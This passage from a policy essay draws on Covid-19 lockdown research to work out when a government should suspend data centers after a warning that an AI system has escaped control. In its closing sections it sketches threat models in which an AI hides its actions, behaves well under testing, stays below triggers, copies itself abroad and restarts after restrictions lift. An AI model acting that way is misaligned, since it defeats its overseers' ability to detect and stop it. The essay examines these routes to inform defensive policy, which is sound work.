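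If infections had doubled every three days through that week, locking down seven days earlier would have prevented about 80% of deaths, rather than 48%. The delay therefore roughly doubled deaths instead of multiplying them by five. The effect was probably smaller because people had already changed their behavior after 16 March, out of fear or because of the government's advice, so the epidemic was slowing before the order came.

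The estimate that locking down a week earlier could have saved 23,000 lives came from Ferguson's team at Imperial. The team's published study, *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles et al., 2021), put deaths in the first wave at 48,600, and at 25,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400) with the earlier lockdown. The earlier lockdown could therefore have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives, a range that most news reports of the 23,000 figure left out.

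Pei, Kandula and Shaman made a similar estimate for the United States in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020). They built a model in which people in each county catch the virus locally or while traveling between counties. They adjusted each county's transmission rate until the model reproduced the reported cases and deaths from mid-March to early May, which gave them an estimate of how fast transmission had fallen as people began keeping apart. They then moved that fall one week earlier and reran the model. In the May 2020 version of the paper, about 36,000 fewer Americans died by 3 May in this simulation, a 55% reduction. With a two-week shift, about 54,000 fewer died.

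Studies of other countries also found that starting controls a few days earlier or later had large effects. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, a study of Germany, estimated that infected people initially passed on the virus at a rate of 0.41 a day and stopped being infectious at a rate of 0.12 a day. Infections therefore grew at a rate of 0.29 a day, doubling about every 2.4 days, so a five-day delay multiplied them by about four. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, cites a Chinese study that projected 40,991 cases by the end of April if controls had begun five days earlier and 351,874 if they had begun five days later.

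### Objections to the models

Nobody can observe the epidemic that would have followed an earlier lockdown. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the inquiry of presenting speculative modeling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They have a point about the presentation, because Imperial's range is too wide to justify a single figure, but even its low end is 10,000 lives.

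A deeper problem is the assumption that people would have responded the same way to the same measures a week earlier. *Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic* makes a similar assumption when it moves the whole fall in transmission in Britain and the United States by five days. People stayed at home partly because they could see others dying. By 16 March they had seen fewer deaths, so they might have obeyed an order less strictly, and an earlier lockdown might have saved fewer lives than the models predict.

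The statistician Simon Wood questioned whether the lockdown turned the epidemic around. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021), he worked backward from the dates of deaths to estimate when those people caught the virus, and found that fatal infections had probably begun to fall before 23 March. This result depends on how long people took to die after infection, which varied widely. Knock and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that only the lockdown had consistently stopped the epidemic from growing. If Wood is right, the legal order mattered less than the inquiry believed, but the milder measures before it must have mattered more. That would strengthen the case for early action, because Britain could have taken those milder steps sooner and with much less disruption. Hallett says that such restrictions, if introduced earlier, might have made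 the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

Comparisons between real places give more mixed results than simulations. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of an order generally shifted the peak in cases and deaths by only about a day, but places that acted especially late took much longer to reach their peak. The study suggests that an order may do much less good after a threshold date. However, it measured only when epidemics peaked, and two epidemics that peak on the same day can kill very different numbers of people.

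*Disregard of the empirical; optimism of the will* (Campbell and Dowd, 2022) attacks an earlier Imperial forecast of 510,000 British deaths because it assumed that people would carry on as normal during a lethal epidemic. Nobody expected that, so the figure was a poor guide to what would happen without a legal order. The later estimates avoid this mistake because they start from an epidemic in which people did change their behavior. The delay probably caused thousands of deaths in Britain, but the evidence cannot settle whether the number was nearer to 10,000 or 30,000.

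### Whether waiting saved money

A government that closes shops a week later gains a week of trade. But it also starts its lockdown with more infections, and if it won't reopen until infections fall to a certain level, the lockdown has to last longer:

extra days closed = days of delay × (halving time under lockdown ÷ doubling time before it)

If infections double every three days before a lockdown and halve every two weeks during it, starting a week late adds about 33 days to the closure. The British estimate, in which a week's delay roughly doubled deaths, implies slower growth, and at that rate the delay adds about 13 days. In both cases, the delay loses more trading days than it gains.

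Some countries that closed early reopened sooner. Denmark announced the closure of its schools on 11 March 2020, before it had recorded a death from Covid-19, and its youngest pupils returned on 15 April. English schools closed to most children on 20 March and did not begin a phased return until 1 June. New Zealand locked down when it had about 200 known cases and lifted nearly all domestic restrictions by 8 June, almost four weeks before English pubs reopened. According to Hallett, Scotland avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn by quickly imposing strict local measures.

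These comparisons are encouraging but not decisive. Denmark and New Zealand are small and had few infections when they locked down, which would have made a short closure easier in any case. Places that aimed to eliminate the virus also had to close again when it returned. Melbourne spent almost four months under lockdown in 2020, and Auckland spent more than three months under lockdown in 2021.

Delaying a lockdown could also fail to save money, because customers stayed away without an order. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) estimated how much of the fall in American shopping was due to legal restrictions. They used cellphone data on visits to 2.25 million businesses between 1 March and 16 May, according to NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*. Some commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work, include counties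 that had different rules, so they could compare similar businesses in the same local economy under different restrictions.

Visits to businesses fell by more than 60 percentage points, but legal orders accounted for only about 7 of those points, or 12% of the drop. Visits had started to fall before the orders, and they fell more in counties with more deaths. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same trade. When states repealed their orders, visits recovered only slightly. A Becker Friedman Institute update that added two later periods found effects of similar size, 8.9% compared with 7.7% for the spring stay-at-home orders.

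Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues (2020) found much the same in *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity during the COVID-19 pandemic in Scandinavia*. Spending by a large bank's customers fell by 29% in Denmark, which closed many businesses, and by 25% in Sweden, which left most open. The two studies measured visits and card payments rather than output, and neither covers the cost of closing schools. They still suggest that a government gained little trade by leaving shops open while people were afraid to enter them.

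### The case against lockdowns

The inquiry supports Britain's decision to lock down on 23 March, but Hallett writes that it "does not advocate for national lockdowns, far from it". She reports that lockdowns brought ordinary childhood to a halt, delayed treatment for other illnesses, widened inequalities and severely affected people's mental health. Being told to stay at home discouraged some people from seeking medical help. The inquiry's later report on health care found that delays in diagnosis and treatment had led to some deaths, according to Newswav's *Government’s ‘stay at home’ messaging may have cost thousands of lives*.

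School closures are probably the critics' best example. *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Engzell, Frey and Verhagen, 2021) compared Dutch pupils' test results before and after an eight-week closure with results from the same period in earlier years. The pupils lost about a fifth of a school year, roughly as long as the schools were shut, even though the Netherlands had good internet access. Children of less educated parents lost up to 60% more than others. This loss does not appear in that year's GDP, but it may lower the pupils' earnings for decades.

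Researchers also dispute the benefits of lockdowns. Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2022) pooled earlier studies in *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns on COVID-19 Mortality* and concluded that lockdowns in Europe and the United States had reduced Covid-19 deaths by only 0.2% on average in spring 2020. They later raised the figure to about 3%. Epidemiologists objected that the review excluded modeling studies and gave one paper most of the weight. The review also compared lockdowns with the weakest measures that governments took, rather than with no measures. By contrast, Flaxman and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, credited restrictions with preventing about 3 million deaths in 11 countries, but they counted nearly all voluntary caution as an effect of government measures.

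Sweden is the critics' other main example. It never ordered people to stay at home, and it kept schools open for children under 16. By the end of the first wave, its death rate from Covid-19 was about ten times Norway's and several times Denmark's. But by the end of 2022, it had one of the lowest rates of excess deaths (deaths from all causes above the normal level) in Europe. Sweden's official commission concluded in 2022 that relying mainly on voluntary measures had been fundamentally right. It also said that the government should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020, so Sweden's experience doesn't support waiting.

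Voluntary caution reduces the costs of a lockdown order as well as its benefits, which is a problem for critics who cite it. If people would have stayed at home anyway, the order saved few lives but also did little harm to restaurants. Schools are different, because parents could not choose to reopen them. The argument against lockdowns is therefore strongest where the order stopped something people would otherwise have kept doing, and almost everything that runs in a data center would keep running without an order to suspend it.

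### Support for governments that acted

Lockdowns at first made governments more popular, despite fears that voters would punish them for closing things down. Political scientists happened to be running a survey in 15 Western European countries between 2 March and 3 April 2020, according to King's College London. Some people answered before their country locked down and others afterward. Blais, Bol and colleagues (2020) compared the two groups in *Covid-19 lockdowns* and found that lockdowns had increased support for the party in power, trust in government and satisfaction with democracy. They concluded that people reward governments for strict measures "at least in the short term".

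Infections were also rising quickly in the days between the two groups' answers. Schraff (2021), in *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic*, used Dutch data to separate the effect of the lockdown from that of rising infections, and attributed the increase in trust mainly to anxiety about the infections. If that is right, people rallied around their leaders because they were afraid, and would have done so without a lockdown.

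Support lasted longer in some countries than in others. Surveys in Denmark and New Zealand found more trust in government during roughly the first three weeks of lockdown. In YouGov's British polls, about seven in ten people thought in late March that the government was handling the virus well, but only about a third did by October. By then, Johnson's government had made other mistakes, and his chief adviser had reportedly broken the rules. In New Zealand, where the first lockdown had ended the outbreak, the governing party won half the vote that October. Support probably lasts longer when people can see that a closure worked.

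A government that suspended data centers could not count on the same support. By late March 2020, Europeans had seen news coverage of Italian hospitals filling up. In an AI emergency, many people might see their bank's app fail before they saw any harm from the AI system. If Schraff is right that fear produced the support for lockdowns, a suspension early enough to prevent visible harm would also prevent much of the fear that would lead people to support it.

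### An unknown rate of growth

By mid-March 2020, epidemiologists could estimate the epidemic's doubling time from several countries' records. Nobody has such records for an AI system that has escaped human control. It might copy itself to new machines as fast as it could steal access to them, or it might stay where it was for months. A week's delay would multiply the harm by 128 if the harm doubled every day, but would add only about 18% if it doubled every month. A week's delay roughly doubled deaths in England, but the British figures don't show how fast the harm from an AI system would grow, so officials should not assume that a week's delay would double that harm too.

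Statisticians can also track the spread of a virus because it does not react to being measured. An AI system that concealed its actions could look harmless throughout an investigation, so seeing no increase in harm would be weak evidence that officials had time. In a fast epidemic there is "effectively no time to learn" about the disease before deciding, according to *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*. An AI incident might allow days of useful investigation or none, and officials may not know which.

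Britain reacted late to COVID-19 partly because it could not test enough people. A government without records of which data centers have AI chips, or without access to operators' logs, would be slow to react for a similar reason. With reliable logs, though, an investigator might trace an AI system's activity within hours, whereas doctors had to wait weeks to learn which patients would die.

### Partial measures

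Partial measures work against a virus. If each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, a 60% cut in contacts brings that down to one, and the epidemic stops growing although people still meet. Britain's advice of 16 March probably slowed the spread even though many people ignored it.

Partial shutdowns may not work the same way against software. If a system can copy itself, switching off 60% of the machines that run it leaves it able to spread again from the other 40%. Switching off only some machines might still help if the system needs a lot of computing to do serious damage. But suspending half of a nation's data centers could bring far less than half the benefit of suspending them all.

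A narrow order can still be the right one if officials know where every copy is running. Scotland's strict, quick local measures are a partial precedent. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, a British modeling study, notes that measures that start everywhere at once can come too early in some places and too late in others. This is another reason to start with the suspected data centers.

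### Costs that the order itself creates

Much of the pandemic's economic loss would have happened without lockdown orders, whereas almost all of the loss from a data center suspension would come from the order itself. Customers might stop using a suspected model, and developers might pause their own training, but few banks would switch off their servers over a warning about someone else's AI system.

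The fourteen-day full suspension in the invented country cost $7.25 billion in lost output. If the order's share of the losses were the same as in American shopping during the pandemic, it would be responsible for only about $0.85 billion, and the rest would be lost anyway. There is no reason to expect the same share here, so a minister has to count the whole amount. Each day of waiting would also avoid a day's losses, at least if the alarm proved false. Officials should therefore be most careful not to apply to data centers the finding that lockdowns cost little more than inaction.

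Delay would not necessarily make a suspension longer. A lockdown lasts longer when it starts with more infections, but the length of a suspension depends mainly on how long investigators need. If they can check 50 sites a day, they need two days to search for a system on 100 sites. The search would take ten days if the system spread to 500 sites before ministers acted, but still only two if it did not spread.

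### Whether stopping early works at all

A short lockdown early in an epidemic may do little more than delay it, because almost everyone can still catch the virus when the lockdown ends. The delay is valuable if a country uses it to build up testing, prepare hospitals or develop a vaccine. Britain entered its first lockdown without a strategy for leaving it, and none of its four governments paid enough attention to the possibility of a second wave.

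A data center suspension could work better than a lockdown in one respect, because officials can delete a model but not a virus. If every copy of a dangerous model is on machines they control, they can stop it for good. If a copy has already reached another country, it can return as the virus did with travelers. Acting early could therefore matter even more than it did in 2020, because a single day's delay might be enough for a copy to leave. A suspension that begins after that would do as much economic and political damage as an early one, with few of the benefits.

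### How anyone would recognize a false alarm

The warnings about Covid-19 proved correct, which biases any lesson about delay drawn from it. In 1976, after a soldier died of swine flu at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccinations stopped in December, after some recipients had developed a paralyzing nerve disorder. In hindsight, waiting a few months would have been better. To judge how quickly to act on warnings in general, officials would need to study false ones too, and delayed lockdowns provide no evidence of how often those occur.

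If the danger of the virus had been exaggerated in 2020, that would have become clear fairly soon. Hospitals went on admitting patients during the lockdown, laboratories could test blood to find out how many people had already had the virus, and officials could compare the results of other countries' policies. A suspended AI system does nothing that officials can observe, so if no harm follows, they cannot tell whether the order worked or there was never any danger.

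Investigators could still examine the stored model and its logs, and run the model on machines with no outside connection. In June 2026, Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models gave the government a concrete reason to doubt the alarm, although Anthropic wanted the order lifted. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well in isolation, so some doubt would remain even if the tests found no problem. As with the ash cloud, ministers would do better to decide before ordering a shutdown how much doubt they would accept when restarting the data centers, because each day of closure will add to the pressure to accept whatever evidence they have.

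## Deciding whether to suspend now or wait

A government that receives a warning can err by suspending data centers over a false alarm and losing their output for nothing, or by waiting while a dangerous system spreads. Officials can use three numbers to calculate how likely the threat must be to be real before waiting is riskier than suspending.

### A rule for one day's delay

The three numbers are p, the chance that the alarm is true; c, the cost of suspending for one day; and D, the extra harm expected from giving the order a day later if the alarm is true. For now, we assume that tomorrow's evidence will settle whether the alarm is true.

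If the alarm is true, the government has to suspend anyway, and the suspension lasts just as long whether it starts today or tomorrow, so waiting saves nothing and loses D. If the alarm is false, a government that suspended today lifts the order tomorrow and loses c, while one that waited loses nothing.

| | Alarm true (chance p) | Alarm false (chance 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend today | Cost of the whole suspension | c |
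| Wait a day | Cost of the whole suspension, plus D | Nothing |

The cost of the whole suspension appears in both rows, so it cancels out. The government should suspend today if

pD > (1 − p)c

which means that p has to be greater than c ÷ (c + D).

Suppose a full suspension in the United States costs $20 billion a day. This is close to the earlier example, in which a one-day order followed by two days of restarting cost the invented country a little over a fifth of a day's output. The same share of American output is about $19 billion. Suppose also that, if the alarm is true, a day's delay would do $500 billion of harm, an invented figure equivalent to 50,000 deaths at $10 million each. The threshold is then 20 ÷ 520, or about 4%. If the chance that the alarm is true is higher than that, the government should suspend, even if the alarm is probably false.

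| Order and harm counted | c | D | Suspend if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full suspension, harm everywhere | $20 billion | $500 billion | 4% |
| Full suspension, only the tenth of the harm that falls at home | $20 billion | $50 billion | 29% |
| Model suspension, only the harm at home | $1 billion | $50 billion | 2% |

A government that counts only harm to its own country needs about seven times as much confidence before it acts as one that counts harm worldwide. A model suspension lowers the threshold back to 2%, provided it stops the system as effectively as the full suspension would.

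Governments may also ignore losses abroad, which makes them too quick to suspend. When American export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models in June, British users lost access without warning, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. In a full suspension, however, most of the cost falls at home, while an escaped system could do damage anywhere, so counting only national interests probably favors waiting. The states asking for the suspension could correct this by sharing the cost. If they paid nine tenths of it, c would fall to $2 billion and the threshold for the second row would drop from 29% back to 4%.

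### Orders that half work and evidence that never comes

A suspension may not stop the system. Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which an American order to cut a data center's power could fail, including trouble finding where the AI agent is running. If an order would prevent only a fraction e of the harm, D in the rule becomes e × D. The threshold for the full suspension rises from 4% to 7% if e is 50%, and to 29% if e is 10%. If copies have already left the country and can do all their damage from abroad, e is close to zero and no level of confidence justifies the order.

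Tomorrow's evidence may also be inconclusive. Let r be the chance that it would clear a false alarm, and assume that the government will suspend tomorrow unless it does. Waiting now saves a day's cost only if the alarm is false and the evidence shows it, so the rule becomes

p × e × D > (1 − p) × r × c

If the order is fully effective and waiting has an even chance of clearing a false alarm, the threshold falls from 4% to 2%. If waiting has no chance of clearing a false alarm (r = 0), it saves nothing, because the government will order the same suspension a day later on the same evidence.

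A government that expects no new evidence may be choosing between suspending now and never suspending. It then has to compare the total cost of the suspension with the total harm it would prevent. Suppose a 14-day suspension would cost $280 billion and would prevent $2 trillion of harm if the alarm were true. The suspension is worth ordering only if the probability that the alarm is true is above 14%.

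If officials think an alarm is 5% likely to be true and decisive evidence will arrive tomorrow, they should suspend today, since 5% is above the 4% threshold and they risk only one day's output. If no evidence is coming, they should not suspend at all, since 5% is below the 14% threshold for that case. Expecting to know more tomorrow can therefore be a reason to suspend for one day, although people often give it as a reason to wait.

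Carrying out an order also takes time. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. If lawyers and engineers need two days to prepare, a minister who waits a day for evidence delays the shutdown by a day. The government could avoid this delay by starting preparations at once and canceling them if the alarm proved false. Drafting court papers and sending engineers to the sites would cost very little compared with c.

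### Why waiting can be valuable

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly for dams and forests. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that a project can be worth postponing even when its expected benefits exceed its costs. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) illustrates the argument with a piece of land that someone can develop or preserve in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and people learn what the land is worth only at the start of the second period.

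Suppose a dam would bring in $60 million in each of two periods, for a total of $120 million if it is built now. The wild valley it would flood is worth $50 million in the first period and, with equal odds, either $100 million or nothing in the second. An analyst who works with averages values the valley at $50 million in the second period, less than the dam. On that estimate, preserving the valley first would mean building the dam later, for a total of $110 million, so building now looks better.

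That calculation leaves out the chance to learn. If the owners preserve the valley, they can keep it when it turns out to be worth $100 million and build the dam when it turns out to be worth nothing. The second period is then worth $80 million on average (half of $100 million plus half of $60 million) and the total is $130 million, so they should wait. The extra $20 million is the option value:

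option value = average of the best choice in each case − best choice on average

It can never be negative, because the owners are free to ignore what they learn.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same idea to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a factory costs $1,000 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50 with equal odds. At a discount rate of 10%, building today has an expected profit of $100. If the firm waits a year, it builds only if the price rises, for a profit of $650. The expected profit from waiting is therefore $325, which is worth $295 today, almost three times the profit from building now. Fisher showed that this model and the environmental one are mathematically equivalent, and that waiting has value in both only because the decision-maker learns something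 in the meantime.

The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. An AI alarm certainly involves uncertainty, but the opportunity to learn is less certain, particularly since an AI system may hide what it is doing. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's result assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption may not hold for a suspension. Investigators might learn less because the system has stopped acting, or more because they can examine the machines safely.

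Irreversible losses matter most in this decision, and either choice can cause them. If the government suspends the data centers, it can lift the order the next day, but it can't recover the lost output. If it waits, a model could spread to thousands of computers abroad, and the government couldn't recall the copies. When the harm from waiting would be permanent, a short suspension keeps the government's options open.

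In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) describes the same conflict in climate policy. A policy's costs are partly irreversible, which is a reason to wait, but so is environmental damage, which is a reason to act early. In one version of his model, society can pay a fixed sum to end emissions for good, while the damage from pollution fluctuates unpredictably. Society should then act only when the damage reaches γ ÷ (γ − 1) times the usual cost-benefit threshold, where γ depends on the discount rate, the trend in damage and how much it fluctuates. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend and fluctuations of about 20% a year, γ is 2, so the damage has to be twice the usual threshold.

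That factor does not apply to an order that a minister can cancel after a day. It would be more relevant if the order were hard to undo, for example because it bankrupted data center companies. Sims's *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* lists political inflexibility among the causes of irreversible cost, and notes that this economic irreversibility often matters more than irreversible environmental damage. Politicians who had shut down the country's data centers might well hesitate to lift the order, since any later incident would be their fault. A suspension meant to be short could then become a long one, and the case for waiting would be stronger than the one-day rule suggests.

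### When waiting is right

Most warnings will probably be false or minor. Suppose developers and foreign governments send 200 warnings a year and one of them is real. Each warning then has a 0.5% chance of being real, well below the 4% threshold. A government that suspended for a day after every warning would lose $4 trillion a year, more than a tenth of American output. The government needs to screen warnings quickly, and for most of them it should wait for the result before doing anything else.

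False alarms also make later orders less effective. After two or three, operators would comply more slowly, courts would be more skeptical, and the public might ignore instructions in a real emergency. If each false alarm caused $30 billion of this kind of damage on top of the $20 billion in lost output, the threshold for suspending would rise from 4% to 9%.

The order could also cause deaths. In the earlier example, a fourteen-day suspension caused 40 to 400 extra hospital deaths in a country of 20 million. At the same rates, a one-day suspension in the United States, followed by two days of restarting, would kill roughly 150 to 1,500 people. Valued at $10 million each, these deaths would add $1.5 billion to $15 billion to the order's cost and raise the threshold to as much as 6.5%.

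Many people would object to treating these deaths as just another cost. If officials switch off a hospital's records over a false alarm and a patient dies as a result, the government has caused that death. If ministers gave the deaths they cause ten times the weight of those they fail to prevent, the threshold could reach 25%. Philosophers disagree about whether any such weighting is right, but a minister who adopts one has a reason for waiting other than timidity. Exempting hospitals is the better response because it removes most of the problem whatever the weighting.

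The more damage an order does, the more certain a government should be before giving it. Gruetzemacher would require extremely high-confidence verification before any widespread shutdown of power or other critical infrastructure. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for such measures because a false positive would be so harmful. The threshold under the one-day rule also rises with the cost of the order. If cutting the power cost $5 trillion a day and delay still cost $500 billion, the threshold would be 91%. Gruetzemacher concedes that officials may not be able to reach such confidence quickly.

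His own proposal for choosing a threshold is less convincing. Ideally, he would allow a class of measures once the incident had done roughly as much damage as the measures would do. This keeps governments from overreacting, but it depends on damage that has already happened. A system might do little visible harm while it copied itself to other countries, and a government following this rule would wait until a suspension could no longer stop it. The extra harm expected from another day's delay is a better basis for the decision, though it is much harder to estimate.

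### How blame distorts the choice

The public can see what a suspension costs and who ordered it, but not whether it prevented a disaster. If the minister waits and the alarm proves true, the minister shares the blame with the developer that lost control, the advisers who were unsure and perhaps the governments that sent a vague warning. People also tend to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call "omission bias".

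The effect on the threshold can be large. Suppose a minister expects to take the blame for all of the cost of a false alarm but only a fifth of the harm from a delay. The minister's D then falls from $500 billion to $100 billion, and the minister suspends only if the alarm is more than 17% likely to be true. If the minister also counts only the tenth of the harm that occurs at home, D falls to $10 billion and the threshold rises to 67%, so the minister may wait even when the alarm is more likely to be true than false.

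No minister has faced this decision about data centers, so these weights are guesses. *The Logic of Collective Action* and the evidence on disaster spending, discussed earlier, suggest that the pressure exists. Britain's delay in the autumn of 2020 may be an example of ministers hesitating because they knew the harm a closure would do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research on preventing AI from causing human extinction, adds that policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration. A minister near the end of a term would face the harm from a suspension before the election, while the harm from an escaped system might not come until after it.

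Leaders may also be biased toward suspending too soon. After a well-publicized AI disaster abroad, a minister might suspend data centers on very weak evidence for fear of being the one who ignored a warning. A leader might also use emergency powers to look decisive or to punish a company.

To judge whether a delay is justified, an outsider can ask what the minister is waiting for. In a justified delay, the minister is waiting for specific evidence, such as a laboratory's test of the stored model, and knows when it will arrive and what result would lead to a suspension. A minister who says only that the situation is unclear, or who keeps moving the deadline, is probably avoiding the decision. If the test comes back inconclusive and the minister orders a second one, then r was lower, and the case for having waited weaker, than the minister thought.

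Officials can also ask whether they would restart the data centers on today's evidence if the centers were already off. Someone who would leave them off, but wouldn't switch them off today, is favoring the status quo. Restarting has its own costs, so a slight preference for the status quo is reasonable.

### What participants chose in RAND's exercises

The nearest thing to evidence on how officials would decide comes from simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the US president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere.

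In the first half of the two-hour exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

Participants in all four exercises doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the vulnerable machines. They wanted to shut down only the riskiest ones and asked for a list of what to unplug first. They regarded isolating data centers that might be compromised as a "no-regret" option, worth taking whoever was behind the attack. That label is too generous, since isolating a data center could cut off thousands of firms. But the choice fits the one-day rule, because a narrow order does little harm and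 so requires little certainty.

Other responses depended on who had attacked. If China was responsible, participants wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive and highly valued identifying the attacker quickly. Waiting for evidence makes sense here, because the wrong response could start a war or drive away a necessary partner.

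Smith and colleagues found that not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed participants toward more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. They also knew that their emergency measures would have large side effects on the economy and society, but they did not know how large, and they asked for estimates.

The exercises are weak evidence about whether real ministers would wait too long. Smith and colleagues do not report how many participants favored each option. The first scenario began with 26 deaths, so it did not test how people respond to a warning before any visible harm. Participants played cabinet secretaries for only two hours and faced no pressure from developers' executives and no risk of losing an election. The preference for targeted shutdowns is more informative because it appeared in all four groups, but the same organization designed the scenario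 and interpreted the discussions.

### How much it is worth paying to reduce AI risk

So far, D has been an invented number. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to estimate what a society should pay to lower the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from the $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year.

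How much to spend then depends on whether the spending works. In Jones's model, people give up some consumption now to lower a one-time risk of extinction, and the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of 180 years, the formula implies that society should spend about 1.8% of its income. Jones considers these values cautious. His full baseline calculation gives 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, even though it counts only people alive today.

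Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In a third of the runs, it was zero, because the risk was very small or the money did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, uses a different model and reaches a higher figure of at least 10% of consumption every year, even if the risk is as low as the more optimistic AI experts believe.

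The value of life used in these budgets can also be applied to suspending data centers, although the budgets themselves are for reducing risk over many years. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A fourteen-day full suspension at $20 billion a day costs $280 billion, so it would be worth ordering if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about one in 12,000.

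That argument can't guide a decision, because it would justify a suspension on almost any frightening warning. Nobody can tell a one-in-12,000 chance from a one-in-a-million chance, yet the suspension is a bargain in the first case and a huge waste in the second. Agencies also derive the $10 million figure from what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and it may not apply to the death of a whole population. Still, the calculation shows that ministers can't dismiss a suspension just because it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They need to know whether the danger is real and whether the order would stop it. In the one-third of Jones's runs where the answer was zero, one of those conditions failed.

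Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He accepts that the analogy is limited and that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. The comparison is also a poor guide to what governments will order, because the shopping data discussed earlier suggest that most of the loss came from people's own caution, although Gilson attributes it to lockdowns and other public health measures.

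### Triggers agreed in advance

If a government decides beforehand what evidence will trigger which order, a minister can point to the rule in an emergency, and critics have less reason to blame the minister personally. Officials can also set the thresholds before they know which company will bear the loss. But none of the recent proposals seems to do this well. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, argued in November 2026 that three proposals from California and Congress assume someone can recognize an imminent catastrophe but don't define what evidence would show one.

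A trigger for suspension should describe something an official can check within hours, such as "two laboratories that don't compete with each other confirm that a copy of the model is running outside the developer's control." A trigger like "a credible risk of catastrophe" would just restart the argument over whether to suspend. Each trigger should lead to a particular order, and wider orders should require more evidence.

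Clear triggers have weaknesses too. An AI system that knew the rules could try to stay just below them, and a hostile state could fake evidence to trick a country into damaging its own economy with a suspension. Nobody can list every kind of incident in advance. A government could therefore make suspension the default when the conditions are met, and require a minister who decides to wait to explain why in writing within hours. That leaves room for judgment and records the decision to wait, which people could otherwise overlook because of omission bias.

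### A narrow order first

Suppose a full suspension would prevent all of the $500 billion in harm, while a model suspension would cost $1 billion a day and prevent half of it. Comparing the two orders with each other and with waiting gives three ranges:

| Chance that the alarm is true | Best choice for today |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4% | Wait |
| 0.4% to 7% | Model suspension |
| Above 7% | Full suspension |

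The full suspension is better than doing nothing once the chance passes 4%, but the model suspension is better still up to 7%. Without the model suspension as an option, a government facing a 2% chance would have to wait. Gruetzemacher proposes a similar series of escalating responses for incidents in which an AI system is working against human control. Officials would start with monitoring and isolation, and each harsher step would need approval from a higher level of government.

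Going step by step is risky because the first step may warn the AI system. A system that could detect the narrow order might copy itself elsewhere before the wider order took effect, and the narrow order would then prevent much less than half of the harm. Officials could reduce this risk by disconnecting the suspected machines from the network before switching anything off, and by having the wider order ready to sign.

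### Orders that end by themselves

An order that expires after, say, 72 hours unless the government renews it is easier to give, because a mistake would do less harm. It also makes ministers review the evidence again, which helps with the political inflexibility that Sims describes. Gruetzemacher, however, prefers to keep measures in place until the threat is verifiably gone. He imagines a hostile system that stores copies of itself on people's devices, along with a small program that reads the news and restarts the system once the restrictions are relaxed. A published expiry date would help such a system by revealing in advance when the restrictions might end.

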